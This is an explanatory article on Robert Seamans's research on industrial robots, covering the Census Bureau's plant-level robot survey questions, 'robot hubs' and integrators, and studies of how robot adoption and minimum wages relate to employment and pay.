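# Robert Seamans's research on industrial robots and their effects on work

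## The missing data on robots, and the survey built to supply them

Robert Seamans is a professor of management at New York University's Stern School of Business who studies how firms adopt industrial robots and artificial intelligence (AI), and how both affect work. In 2015 and 2016 he was senior economist for technology, innovation and competition policy at the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president on the economy. The earliest robot work on his CV dates from 2017. His best-known robot papers are about which factories adopt robots, where and why, and how robots affect workers' health. He relies on other economists for estimates of how many American jobs robots create or destroy, and has long argued that they lacked the data to answer the question properly.

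An industrial robot is a reprogrammable, automatically controlled machine, usually an arm, that does physical work in a factory, such as welding or moving parts. Economists cannot work out from theory alone whether robots raise or lower employment. A robot takes over tasks from people, so a factory needs fewer workers for each unit it makes. But the robot may also make each unit cheaper, and cheaper goods sell in larger numbers. Suppose 100 workers at a factory make 1,000 parts a day, and robots halve the labour each part requires. The factory then needs 50 workers if orders stay at 1,000, all 100 if lower prices raise orders to 2,000, and 150 if orders reach 3,000.

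Demand responds more strongly in some markets than in others. In *Artificial Intelligence, Labor, Productivity, and the Need for Firm-Level Data*, Raj and Seamans (2019) cite the economist James Bessen, who argued that new technology adds jobs where much demand is still unmet. He linked computers to job losses in manufacturing, where demand was already largely met. In a 2017 letter included in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Supplementary Supporting Materials Regarding Robotics Use Questions*, the Robotic Industries Association, a trade group, described Vickers Engineering, a Michigan machining firm that bought robots because it could not keep people in dull jobs. Vickers then won new business and ended up with more employees. A single case is weak evidence of the overall effect on jobs, and the letter does not cover what happened at the firms that competed for the same orders.

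### What researchers had before 2018

Most studies of robots drew on one source, the yearly counts of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). Since 1993, the IFR has collected figures from its members, typically large robot makers such as FANUC, KUKA and Yaskawa, and sorted them by country, year, industry and use. The counts work well for national totals. For example, the trade magazine American Machinist, in *New Robot Installations Dropped in Latest Summary* (2024), used them to report that US manufacturers had 381,964 robots in use in 2023 and that the car industry accounted for a third of that year's new installations.

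The IFR's figures are much less useful for studying a particular town or factory, since the IFR gives none for individual US states, let alone plants. Raj and Seamans also noted that the IFR leaves out single-purpose machines, cannot assign some robots to any industry, and uses its own industry categories, which researchers must translate before they can match robots to American employment figures.

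The European Manufacturing Survey, which research institutes have run since 2001, collects data from robot users, but it covers only about 3,000 firms in seven countries and excludes firms with fewer than twenty employees. It also surveys firms rather than individual plants, and a firm may own several plants. The US Census Bureau and the Department of Defense once ran a better survey, the Survey of Manufacturing Technology, which asked 10,000 plants about seventeen technologies in 1988, 1991 and 1993. The Bureau then dropped it for lack of money.

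So economists who wanted to study American regions had to infer where the robots were. Seamans and his co-authors describe the usual method in Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues (2023), *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments*. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo made it popular. It shares out each industry's national stock of robots according to employment: an area with 2 percent of the country's car workers gets 2 percent of the car industry's robots. Adding up an area's robots across industries and dividing by its workforce gives its imputed robot exposure, which in its simplest form is

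Exposureₐ = Σᵢ (Lₐᵢ / Lₐ) × (Rᵢ / Lᵢ)

Here Lₐᵢ is the number of people in area *a* who work in industry *i*, and Lₐ is the total number employed in the area. Rᵢ is the national number of robots in the industry and Lᵢ is its national workforce, so the last term is robots per worker.

The method works only if each industry's robots are spread across the country in the same way as its workers. Suppose two towns each have 10,000 workers, with 2,000 in car plants, 1,000 in food plants and 7,000 in jobs without robots. Nationally, the car industry has 80 robots per thousand workers and the food industry has 5. Both towns score 0.2 × 80 + 0.1 × 5 = 16.5 robots per thousand workers, or 165 robots each. If the car plants in one town actually had 320 robots and those in the other had none, the scores would be the same. An economist would want to compare these towns because they differ in little besides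 robots, but they are identical in the imputed data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues later found from plant records that robots are far more geographically concentrated than their industry's workers.

### The case for asking factories

In a January 2017 Forbes article, *We Won't Even Know If A Robot Takes Your Job*, Seamans (2017) wrote, "Robots are everywhere, except, as it turns out, in the data." He pointed out that the president's 2016 economic report and two recent academic studies of robots all drew on the same data source.

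He later made the argument to economists with Manav Raj, then a doctoral student at Stern. Studies of robots and jobs had reached conflicting results, with Acemoglu and Restrepo finding losses in the US and others finding offsetting gains elsewhere. Raj and Seamans thought that totals by country or industry could not show why. Within one industry, one plant may buy a robot to do its welders' tasks (substitution) while another buys one that makes its welders more productive (augmentation). An industry total combines the two, and it does not show which kinds of firm invest or how competition affects the decision. New businesses are also an unknown, since a founder may not know how to fit robots into a workforce or may be unable to raise the money for them.

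The regional question bore most directly on policy. Industries cluster geographically, so if robots replace workers in one industry, the places that depend on it for jobs and tax revenue may suffer while national figures barely change. Raj and Seamans suggested that officials with regional data could simulate whether a state's unemployment insurance fund would have enough money. They also noted that a government deciding whether to tax or subsidise robots needs to know whether they replace labour or complement it.

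They wanted governments to collect data systematically from firms and, better still, from individual plants. They thought a census would be the most comprehensive source, and the Census Bureau could link the answers to employment records. The bureau could create a new survey or add questions to an existing one. Private surveys would be quicker and could go into more detail, but they would raise doubts about who responds and who may use the results. They saw the discontinued technology survey as a model, provided that a new version also covered how intensively plants used each technology and for which tasks.

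### How the questions took shape

By then Seamans was already working on a smaller version of this. In April 2017 he and Javier Miranda, an economist at the Census Bureau, proposed adding robot questions to the Bureau's Annual Survey of Manufactures (ASM). Buffington, Miranda and Seamans (2018) described what followed in a working paper, *Development of Survey Questions on Robotics Expenditures and Use in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments*. The ASM went to about 50,000 plants a year and already collected data on each plant's inputs, output and investment. About 15,600 plants, most of them large, were certain to be selected, so researchers could hope to follow the same factory before and after it bought robots.

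The original proposal covered only spending on robotic equipment and on fitting it into particular jobs such as assembly. Reviewers inside the Bureau also wanted a measure of the robots a plant already had. They suspected that managers would struggle to put a value on those robots, so the team drafted two sets of questions. The first covered the gross dollar value of the plant's robotic equipment and the year's spending on it. The second covered how many robots the plant used, what they cost on average and how many it had bought that year.

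The Bureau then tested the draft questions on manufacturers in interviews of about an hour, which it calls cognitive testing, to check whether people understood the questions and had the records to answer them. To find plants with robots, the team combined the trade association's shipment figures with counts of plants by metropolitan area. The team went to Detroit and Chicago in September 2017 and made a supplementary trip to Philadelphia and New Jersey. Even so, many firms refused to take part, and the team had trouble finding manufacturers that owned robots.

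The team changed the questions substantially after the interviews. Some respondents took "gross value" to mean current market value, while others took it to mean purchase price or book value after depreciation. Book value was easy to look up but often misleading, because accountants may write a robot down to zero while it still has years of use left. The team dropped the question, along with one about average price, which respondents found tedious to calculate and of doubtful use. A deeper problem was that companies had the invoices, but none of their asset registers marked which purchases were robots, so companies with more equipment found it harder to answer. Some respondents said they would just call the plant manager for an estimate.

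The team also had to define what counts as one robot. It started from the international standard behind the IFR's definition, so that the two sets of figures would be comparable. An early draft, the U.S. Census Bureau's *ASM Robotics Draft Questions, Version B*, described a robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable and multipurpose machine. After the first interviews, the team replaced "multipurpose" with "adaptable" and added lists of equipment to include and exclude. A welding cell with several arms would count as several robots. Computer-controlled machine tools and automated guided vehicles would not count, though several manufacturers in the second round of interviews, in early 2018, thought they should. Others understood the counting rule but said they would count their own way.

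After that round the Bureau's testing staff recommended leaving out the counts altogether. They expected large companies to give poor figures or none, although they did not strongly object to a trial. The team kept the counts, made last changes after four telephone interviews in April 2018, and settled on three questions for the 2018 survey:

- how many industrial robots were in operation at the plant;
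- how many industrial robots the plant purchased that year;
- how much it spent on new and used industrial robotic equipment.

Beside the two counts they put a box where a respondent who could not give a number could explain why.

### How far to trust the answers

Roughly two-thirds of American manufacturing plants, about 187,000, are too small to receive an ASM form. The Bureau fills in their figures from administrative records or statistical estimates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore studied only plants that were eligible for a form and answered it, about 35,000 in 2018. Because robot users tend to be large, this sample probably misses few of them for now. The gap will matter more if robots become cheap enough for small workshops.

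Missing answers are harder to repair. The Bureau normally imputes them, estimating what a plant would have reported from data on similar plants. This works badly for robots because few plants have them. In *Imputing Establishment Robotics Data*, Goldschlag, Jones and colleagues (2022) tried several methods and found that simple regressions on state, industry, size and age beat more complex machine-learning models. They still had great difficulty identifying which plants had robots. But their totals for states and industries were sound, so the published tables are more reliable than any estimate for a single plant.

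The Bureau has also asked about robots in the Annual Business Survey (ABS), which it sends to firms in all sectors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the ABS and ASM answers of manufacturers that own a single plant, so that "firm" and "plant" meant the same thing. The answers agreed for 86.3 percent of these manufacturers, but most had reported no robots in either survey. Only 10.3 percent reported robots in both, while 9.9 percent did so only in the ABS and 3.8 percent only in the ASM. Fewer than half of the firms that reported robots at least once therefore did so both times. Some of the differing answers may be consistent, since the ABS question covered 2015 to 2017 and the ASM question covered 2018. The ASM form also gave a much fuller definition of a robot. But because 20.2 percent of these firms reported robots in the ABS and only 14.1 percent in the ASM, anyone who quotes a national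 rate of robot use should name the survey behind it.

### The survey after 2021

The Bureau asked the three questions in every ASM from 2018 to 2021 and published the results as *Annual Survey of Manufactures Industrial Robotic Equipment*, a set of tables it labels experimental. Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* that the Bureau merged the ASM into a new Annual Integrated Economic Survey (AIES) in 2023. The Bureau asked the robot questions at least once more, in the manufacturing part of its 2022 Economic Census, and released those figures in August 2025 as *Manufacturing Industrial Robotic Equipment* (2025). The response rate was 60 percent.

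It is unclear whether the Bureau has counted robots at individual plants since then. The U.S. Census Bureau's *The Annual Integrated Economic Survey (AIES) Combines Collection of Key Economic Measures* (2024) lists "robotic equipment" among the new survey's topics but does not specify whether companies report it for each plant. The phrase may refer only to robot spending by whole companies, which the Bureau had tracked since 2018 in another survey that it merged into the AIES. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Content Changes Between the 2024 and 2025 AIES* lists a new question about AI expenses and a new breakdown of investment by type of equipment, which a subsample of companies will report every five years, but it does not mention robots. If the AIES has no plant-level count, the next obvious chance to collect one is the 2027 Economic Census.

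In February 2021, while the ASM questions were still running, Seamans called for a more permanent survey. In *Robot census*, published with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, he urged Congress to fund a short annual survey of technology use in plants, shops and other workplaces across many industries. Annual data would let researchers track changes, and the survey would go to each workplace because company totals obscure the link between machines and the people who work alongside them. He suggested a yes-or-no question for each technology, from robots to machine learning. This would avoid the counting problems found in the interviews but lose the detail on intensity that he and Raj had wanted. He thought cost was the biggest obstacle but gave no estimate of it.

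Dinlersoz and colleagues cite his proposal and make the case for the Bureau's existing practice of adding technology questions to surveys it already runs. This lets researchers relate a firm's technology to its management practices or expectations, which a separate survey might never cover. They acknowledge that definitions and samples vary from one survey to the next, as they did between the ASM and the ABS. The Bureau's only business survey devoted to technology use was the Survey of Manufacturing Technology, last run in 1993.

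## Which factories use robots, and where

According to the Annual Survey of Manufactures, 9.8 percent of plants had robots in 2018. These plants tended to be large, and they employed 22.5 percent of manufacturing workers. In 2019 the figures were 11.1 percent and 25.7 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took these rates from the U.S. Census Bureau's first release of the data, and the bureau has since revised both years. A plant counts as having robots if it reports any in operation, any purchases that year or any spending on robotic equipment. All its workers count as exposed to robots, including those who don't work near one.

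The latest official figures come from the 2022 Economic Census. *The Robots Nobody Bought*, a newsletter article on robotics policy from The Body Problem, reports that 6.4 percent of plants had robots and that these plants employed about a quarter of manufacturing workers. The share of plants was down from 11.1 percent, but factories probably did not give up their robots. The share of workers hardly changed, as one would expect if the census simply included more very small plants. Robot installations have also grown recently. Assembly Magazine (2026) reports IFR figures showing that US installations rose 11 percent in 2025, to 38,000 robots.

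The share of workers employed at plants with robots varies widely by industry. In 2018, it was 39.3 percent in transportation equipment, 27.3 percent in electrical equipment and appliances, and 3.8 percent in leather goods.

### Large plants, whatever their age

Brynjolfsson and colleagues broke down the 2018 answers by plant size and age. The table gives the percentage of plants in each group that had robots.

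| Workers at the plant | 0–5 years old | 6–15 years | 16–41 years | 42 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 20–99 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| 100–249 | 18.8 | 19.7 | 19.6 | 19.7 |
| 250 or more | 25.7 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 29.4 |

Robot use rises steeply with a plant's size but barely changes with its age. Among plants of the same age and industry whose parent firms were similar in size and age, those with at least 250 workers were 24 percentage points more likely to have robots than those with fewer than 20. Plants owned by the largest firms were about 2 percentage points less likely to have robots than plants of the same size owned by the smallest firms.

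Large plants may be more likely to own at least one robot partly because they have more production lines. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that robots per worker also rise with plant size, which the number of lines alone would not explain. They suggest that there may be a minimum scale below which robots do not pay.

The Body Problem attributes that minimum to the cost of fitting a robot into a factory. Besides the robot, the buyer needs a fixture to hold each part at the right angle, a safety cage, and weeks of an engineer's time to set the machine up. A small workshop spreads these costs over fewer parts. Answers to the 2023 Annual Business Survey fit this explanation. Among firms that thought robots were applicable to their business, about one in five of those with one to four employees used them, compared with about four in five of the largest. The gap was smaller for specialised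 software, at 78 versus 92 percent.

A voluntary survey from the same period found a much higher rate of robot use. Leigh, Lee and Kraft, in *Disparities in Robot Adoption among U.S. Manufacturers*, found robots at 27 percent of plants in late 2018. They approached only plants with at least ten workers, which would raise the figure somewhat, and just 5.3 percent replied. Plants with robots were probably more willing to respond. The Census Bureau's survey is compulsory, a strength that the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research emphasises in *What 'Robot Hubs' mean for the future of US manufacturing*. Even so, about three in ten plants in the Census sample gave no usable answer about robots.

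### Do robot plants need more workers or fewer?

The researchers next looked for other traits associated with having robots. They ran linear regressions in which the outcome is 1 for a plant with robots and 0 for a plant without. Each coefficient is the percentage-point difference in the chance of having robots between plants that differ in one trait but match on the others in the regression.

Capital spending has the strongest link to robot use. Plants in the top quarter for total capital spending were 20 percentage points more likely to have robots than plants in the bottom quarter. After the researchers controlled for size, age, industry, state and other traits, the top quarter for spending on equipment other than information technology (IT) still led the bottom quarter by 10 points. Part of this link is circular, because a robot is itself capital equipment. The link with IT spending is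 much weaker and mostly reflects the larger size of plants with robots. The top quarter for IT spending led by about 3 points at first, but the gap shrank to under 1 point and lost statistical significance once the regression included plant size.

Two other traits seem more directly related to jobs. Plants with robots have a larger share of production workers and lower average pay. Both links are weak. Production workers make up 74 percent of the average plant's workforce, and a plant one standard deviation higher, at 95 percent, is about 0.8 percentage points more likely to have robots. A plant with pay one standard deviation above average is about 0.6 percentage points less likely to have them. All the traits and controls together account for about 11 percent of the variation in robot use.

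In the working paper's conclusion, Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that plants with robots have "higher earnings per worker", but their regressions and introduction both give lower earnings. The word "higher" is evidently a mistake, since the abstract of a later short version, Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues (2025), *Robot Hubs and the Use of Robotics in US Manufacturing Establishments*, also gives lower pay.

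The researchers concluded from these patterns that, at face value, robots are "mostly complements to production workers, not substitutes for them". Axios' *The Midwest is America's robot capital* (2023) repeated this as a main finding but left out "at face value". The qualification matters because the data come from a single year and cannot show what happened when a plant bought its robots. Suppose a plant has 200 workers, 180 of them in production, and robots replace 40 of the 180. Production workers then make up 140 of the remaining 160, or 87.5 percent, which is still a much larger share than at the average plant. Factories with a lot of manual work may also buy robots because they have more to automate.

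Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025), in *Robots and Work*, followed American plants from 2010 to 2022. Employment at plants that adopted robots rose about 15 percent relative to similar plants that did not, while the non-adopters lost employment. The robots may not have caused this difference, since a plant with many orders may buy robots and hire people at the same time. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, found in French data that rising demand made robot imports and jobs grow together, but automation that did not stem from a firm's own demand led to job losses.

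Seamans now makes a weaker claim than the one in the working paper. In a November 2025 interview, *Robert Seamans On The Economic Effects Of AI* (Singh, 2025), he said that the data available to economists make it very hard to tell whether firms use robots to augment workers or replace them.

### Finding the robot hubs

Robot use is highest in the Midwest. *The Midwest and Great Plains Are Regional Leaders in Industrial Robot Usage* (2022), published by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, reports that 39.5 percent of Michigan's manufacturing workers were in plants with robots in 2019, the highest share of any state. Iowa had the highest share of plants with robots, at 18.6 percent to Michigan's 18.5 percent.

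Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at smaller areas, each consisting of a town or city and the surrounding counties its commuters come from. The top tenth of these areas had over 77 percent of all robots, and the bottom half had almost none. These are raw counts, so the concentration partly reflects that some areas have far more factories than others. It also reflects where different industries are located.

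To separate out the effect of industry, Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Hubs*, compared each industry's robot use in each state with its national rate. Weighted by employment, 15 percent of these combinations were more than 5 percentage points below the national rate and 16 percent were more than 5 points above it. They give vehicle manufacturing as an example. In the quarter of states with the lowest use, an average of under 1 percent of the industry's plants had robots, compared with 39 percent in the highest quarter.

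That contrast probably exaggerates the role of location. The industry category covers all transportation equipment, including aircraft and ships, so a state that builds ships may differ in robot use from one that makes car parts because the work is different. Ranking states by robot use also guarantees some gap between top and bottom, especially when a state has only a few plants.

The researchers then defined a robot hub, an area whose plants use robots more than its mix of industries would predict. They identified hubs in three steps:

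1. For each industry in an area, they took the percentage of plants with robots and subtracted the national percentage for that industry.
2. They averaged these differences across the area's industries, giving more weight to industries with more reporting plants.
3. They called the area a hub if its average was in the top quarter of all areas and at least 20 of its plants had reported.

For example, an area might have 30 car-parts plants and 20 food plants. If 9 of the car-parts plants have robots, that is 30 percent, or 10 points above the national rate of 20 percent for that industry. If 1 of the food plants has them, that is 5 percent, or 5 points below the national rate of 10 percent. Weighted by the number of plants, the area's score is (30 × 10 − 20 × 5) / 50, or 4 points above the rate expected from its mix of industries. The area is a hub if this score puts it in the top quarter.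 A city with many robots may not be a hub if its plants are typical of their industries.

Some areas may qualify as hubs by chance. If each of an area's 20 plants had a 10 percent chance of having robots, four or more would have them about 13 percent of the time, putting the area at least 10 percentage points above expectation. Other areas might qualify because their factories are unusually large. Plant size is the strongest predictor of whether a plant has robots, but the hub measure adjusts only for industry, though Seamans told Singh that the findings hold both firm size and industry constant.

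A separate comparison of individual plants adjusts for size. For each plant, the researchers calculated how many other plants in the same area and industry had robots. Plants in the top quarter on this measure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to have robots than those in the bottom quarter. The gap for plant size is much larger, at 24 points, although SIEPR described nearby robot use as the most important factor. In the 2025 abstract, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the pattern "suggestive of agglomeration and peer effects", meaning that firms benefit from being close together and learn from each other. The pattern may also arise because nearby plants make similar products or use the same engineers.

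### Robot integrators and unions

The researchers looked for traits that hubs share, using 250 areas with complete data. The clearest difference was that hubs were more likely to have a robot integrator, an engineering firm that designs and installs robot systems for manufacturers. About 19 percent of the areas had at least one. An area with an integrator was 24 percentage points more likely to be a hub, and the gap stayed between about 20 and 25 points as the researchers accounted for other local traits. The estimate is imprecise because the sample is small. When the researchers accounted for the most traits, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from about 3 to 36 points.

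Seamans has visited integrators in rural Michigan and Ohio. He described to Singh a space like a large warehouse, where the integrator builds a mock-up of the customer's production line. Its engineers work out which robot to use, what other equipment it needs, and how to rearrange the line around what the robot does well. When everything runs properly, they take the line apart, ship it to the factory and reassemble it. Seamans said that manufacturers may have spent decades perfecting their lines, but they often do not know what current robots can do or what else they would have to buy.

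Leigh and her co-authors cite earlier research on other factory machinery to explain why integrators might need to be nearby even if they can ship a finished line. A manufacturer wants someone who can come quickly when a machine breaks down, and site visits and staff training are easier over short distances. In the researchers' own survey, plants were more likely to adopt robots in regions that already had many robots and many workers with related skills.

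But integrators may also open where factories already use robots or seem likely to buy them. Seamans acknowledged to Singh that he and his co-authors cannot fully determine whether integrators lead to robot use or the reverse. Records of when each integrator opened would let researchers check whether robot use nearby sped up afterwards. Without such evidence, his suggestion to Axios that more integrators could spread robots more evenly is plausible but untested.

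Each additional percentage point of union membership went with a rise of about 1.6 points in the chance that an area was a hub. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer two opposite explanations and do not choose between them. Employers in unionised areas may have more reason to replace workers with robots, or unions may help employers train people to work with robots. The union figures cover an area's whole workforce, so they cannot show whether the plants with robots were unionised. Seamans told Singh that he considers unions less important than integrators.

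Hubs also had a larger share of production workers. In the fullest regression, a history as a major manufacturing centre, the share of graduates and the share of workers in science and engineering jobs made no significant difference. All these local traits together explained only 13 percent of the variation in which areas were hubs, and Brynjolfsson told SIEPR that part of the pattern is unexplained.

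### What hubs mean for imputed robot exposure

The hubs contradict the assumption behind imputed exposure, that an industry's robots are spread in proportion to its workers. Seamans told Singh that one city may have many robots while another with the same mix of industries has hardly any. He thinks the study disproves an assumption that several influential papers rely on.

Economists still use IFR robot stocks to estimate local exposure. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) does so, and notes a further weakness in the figures, which combined the US with Canada and Mexico before 2010.

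Even with hubs, a study based on imputed exposure can be valid, though less precise. It can tolerate errors for individual cities if the estimates are right on average and the errors are unrelated to anything else that affects jobs. The union link is a reason to doubt the second condition, because unions may affect wages and employment directly. The Robot Hubs papers do not report how closely imputed exposure matches the actual number of robots in each area, which would be the most direct check.

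Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest using the location of integrators to improve the estimates. This would probably place the robots more accurately, but it could make the estimates more vulnerable to distortion from local booms. Imputed exposure combines national robot counts with local employment, so a local boom that brings in both robots and jobs does not directly distort it. If integrators move to booming areas, a measure that includes their locations would lose some of that protection.

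The researchers also tested whether hubs were linked to local changes in employment and wages between 1990 and 2007, using data from Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of robots and jobs. They found no significant link between hubs and changes in the share of people with jobs. Areas where hourly wages had grown less were more likely to be hubs, but this link was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for integrators, unions and the other local traits.

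This comparison is a poor test of Acemoglu and Restrepo's results. The hubs date from 2018, eleven years after the end of the period over which they measured changes in wages and employment. Imputed exposure also reflects only an area's mix of industries, whereas the hub measure removes the effect of that mix. A city with many car plants that use robots at the normal rate for car plants would have high imputed exposure but would not be a hub.

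## Statistical studies of robots, jobs, pay and health

Seamans relies on Acemoglu and Restrepo for the effect of robots on American jobs. They compared local areas with high and low imputed robot exposure between 1990 and 2007, and estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment-to-population ratio by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. In a population of 100,000 adults with 60,000 in work, that would mean 60 more robots and 200 fewer people with jobs, or about three jobs lost per robot.

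The economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, whom Seamans also cites, reached a more positive result. They studied industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and found that robots raised productivity without significantly reducing total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of it fell. Because they measured whole industries, they would have missed a café that closed after a nearby car plant cut its workforce. A comparison of areas would include both the café's closure and any new jobs that made up for such losses. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) cites research showing that in Germany, growth outside manufacturing offset the factory jobs lost to robots.

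### Why adopters grow while other firms shrink

Most studies of individual firms find that robot adopters take on more people. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka reported on VoxEU that Spanish adopters' output rose by 20 to 25 percent within four years and their employment by around 10 percent. In the Netherlands, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen found that adopters' output rose by roughly 15 percent and their employment by roughly 4 percent.

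Seamans reconciles these gains with the losses in Acemoglu and Restrepo's work by looking at the firms that do not adopt robots. He told Singh that adopters appear to gain at those firms' expense. Robots lower an adopter's costs, so the firm can cut prices and win orders from competitors, which then need fewer workers. Suppose an industry has 1,000 workers, 200 of them at firms that buy robots. If employment grows by 10 percent at those firms and shrinks by 5 percent at the others, adopters end up with 220 workers and their competitors with 760. The industry has lost 20 jobs even though employment growth was 15 percentage points higher at adopters than at their competitors.

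In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo studied French firms that adopted robots and their competitors. Only 598 of the 55,390 firms adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, but they accounted for a fifth of manufacturing employment. According to MIT News, hours worked at adopters rose by 10.9 percent, while a 20-percentage-point increase in robot use led to a 3.2 percent fall in employment across the industry. The Spanish and Dutch researchers also found job losses at firms whose competitors adopted robots.

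This evidence supports Seamans's explanation, but it does not settle whether total employment falls. In the American plant study described earlier, Adrianto and colleagues found that job gains at plants that adopted robots and losses elsewhere in the same industry roughly cancelled out.

Some workers may lose out even when their firm is growing. The Dutch researchers used individual employees' tax records to compare people whose tasks a robot could do, such as blue-collar workers in routine jobs, with everyone else. After a firm adopted robots, wages were about 5.4 percent lower for those workers and 3.4 percent higher for the others. When the researchers followed the same people over time, the effects shrank to a loss of 1 percent and a gain of 1.5 percent. Part of the original gap arose because, even before buying robots, these firms employed people with higher earning potential in the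 jobs that robots could not do.

### Do robots cause the growth?

In the same November 2025 interview, Seamans said that about half a dozen papers had studied robot adoption by firms and that they "all show" adopters performing better and increasing employment relative to non-adopters. This is true of simple comparisons even in the French study by Bonfiglioli and colleagues, which is the main evidence against a causal interpretation. They identified 859 robot importers among 57,110 manufacturers. After a firm first imported a robot, its employment was about 11 percent higher relative to comparable firms.

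The timing casts doubt on whether robots caused the importers' faster job growth. These firms had already been growing faster than others for five years before they bought a robot, and their lead in employment growth gradually disappeared afterwards. This fits the explanation given earlier, that strong demand leads firms both to hire and to buy robots.

To separate the effects of robots from those of demand, Bonfiglioli and colleagues estimated each firm's exposure to automation from its characteristics at the start of the period, so its later orders could not affect the estimate. They multiplied the share of the firm's jobs that robots could do by a measure of how heavily other firms in its industry had invested in robots. A car-parts maker with many welders scores high on both, while a winery scores low on the second, whatever its workers do.

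Firms with higher scores were more likely to import robots later, and their employment fell relative to less exposed firms. The estimates imply that a typical car-parts maker's employment would fall by 0.30 percentage points a year relative to a typical winery's. In a rougher calculation, the researchers estimated that employment at firms that adopted robots fell by 2.81 percent a year relative to non-adopters.

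These results depend on how the researchers measured robots. The job losses were no longer statistically significant when the researchers included other lifting, handling and welding machinery, or when they replaced the French measure of each industry's robot use with American IFR data. The losses also appeared among exposed firms that had never imported a robot. Some of them may have bought robots from French suppliers, but the exposure score may also reflect some other decline in manual factory work. The losses persisted when the researchers allowed for how routine each firm's work was.

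Seamans's "all show" therefore fairly summarizes what happens to firms that adopt robots compared with other firms, but it is too strong as a claim about robots' effect on employment.

In the 2023 Annual Business Survey, American firms that used robots reported how the technology had changed their number of workers between 2020 and 2022. The most common answer was no overall change, even though about half the firms had adopted robots to automate tasks that people did. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau’s 2023 Annual Business Survey Provides Insight into Technology Adoption*, 9.5 percent reported more workers and 8.1 percent fewer, a difference that was not statistically significant.

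These percentages count firms, so they do not show how many jobs were gained or lost. A workshop that hired one person counts as much as a factory that cut a hundred. The answers also come only from firms with robots and leave out any jobs lost at their competitors.

### Minimum wages and robot adoption

Seamans's latest robot study, *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026), examines whether manufacturers were more likely to adopt robots when the minimum wage rose. Seamans wrote it with four co-authors, including Miranda, who worked with him on the original census questions. They linked Census Bureau records to customs data from 1992 to 2021, a much longer period than the robot survey covers.

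The sample contained about 240,000 single-plant manufacturers, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*. The researchers counted a firm as an adopter once it began importing industrial robots from suppliers in Japan, Germany or Switzerland.

The researchers preferred to compare similar firms in counties on opposite sides of a state border, rather than whole states, which differ in many ways besides their minimum wages. Firms near a border can draw on much the same workers and customers but face different minimum wages. Dube, Lester and Reich (2010), in *Minimum Wage Effects Across State Borders*, had used this design to study restaurants and other low-wage businesses. They found no loss of employment from higher minimum wages and showed that methods ignoring local economic conditions tended to produce false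 evidence of job losses.

In the border comparison, a 10 percent increase in the minimum wage was associated with an 8.4 percent rise in robot adoption. Across all their methods, the researchers estimated a rise of roughly 8 percent, and they kept that estimate in *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), the version the Census Bureau released in July. The result held when they controlled for firm size, age, industry and state right-to-work laws, which bar contracts that require workers to pay union fees.

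The 8 percent is relative to the average adoption rate. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of firms would otherwise adopt robots. An 8 percent increase would raise the rate to 1.08 percent, whereas an increase of 8 percentage points would raise it to 9 percent. Among 240,000 firms, the first would add 192 adopters and the second 19,200. If the true average is also low, NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution* uses a strong phrase, "robot revolution", for the effect.

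In a similar study, *Labor costs and the adoption of robots in China*, Fan, Hu and Tang (2021) compared firms in neighbouring cities on either side of provincial borders. Between 2008 and 2012, a 10 percent rise in the minimum wage increased the probability that a firm adopted robots by 0.11 percentage points, from an average of 0.19 percent. That is a relative increase of more than half, but only about one extra adopter for every 900 firms. They found a negligible effect from 2004 to 2007.

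The American result makes economic sense, since a robot saves more money when the labour it replaces costs more. It is also compatible with the hubs research finding that plants with robots pay slightly less on average, because a higher minimum wage raises costs most at low-paying plants and so gives them the most reason to respond.

Taxes and business subsidies may change at a state line, so Lichtenberg overstates when he writes that the minimum wage is the only meaningful difference between the firms on either side of a border. If a state raised its minimum wage while offering new tax breaks for machinery, researchers comparing firms across the border could attribute to wages some robot purchases that the tax breaks caused.

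#### What the import records leave out

Customs data let the researchers go back decades before the Annual Survey of Manufactures included questions about robots, but they record who imported a robot, which is not always who uses it. A small manufacturer that buys a Japanese robot from an American distributor, or gets one from an integrator as part of a finished production line, would have a robot but no import record. Bonfiglioli and colleagues describe the same problem in French data, as well as the reverse, in which a reseller or integrator that imports robots for its customers appears to be an adopter.

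These gaps could be largest in robot hubs, where integrators are more common. If the records miss the same share of adopters on both sides of each border, the estimated percentage effect can still be about right even though the count of adopters is too low. The estimate would be less reliable if higher wages changed how firms bought robots. For instance, if higher wages led more small firms to hire an integrator, the records would miss some of the purchases the researchers were trying to count.

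The sample also leaves out companies with several plants, which own many of the large factories where robots are most common. Those companies may respond differently. Fan, Hu and Tang found stronger effects at more productive firms, and Lichtenberg cites a Turkish study in which a 33.5 percent minimum-wage rise led medium and large firms to use more robots.

#### The policy lesson

The researchers did not measure how many people lost work after firms bought robots, or whether those people found other jobs. The study therefore cannot show that higher minimum wages reduce employment through automation.

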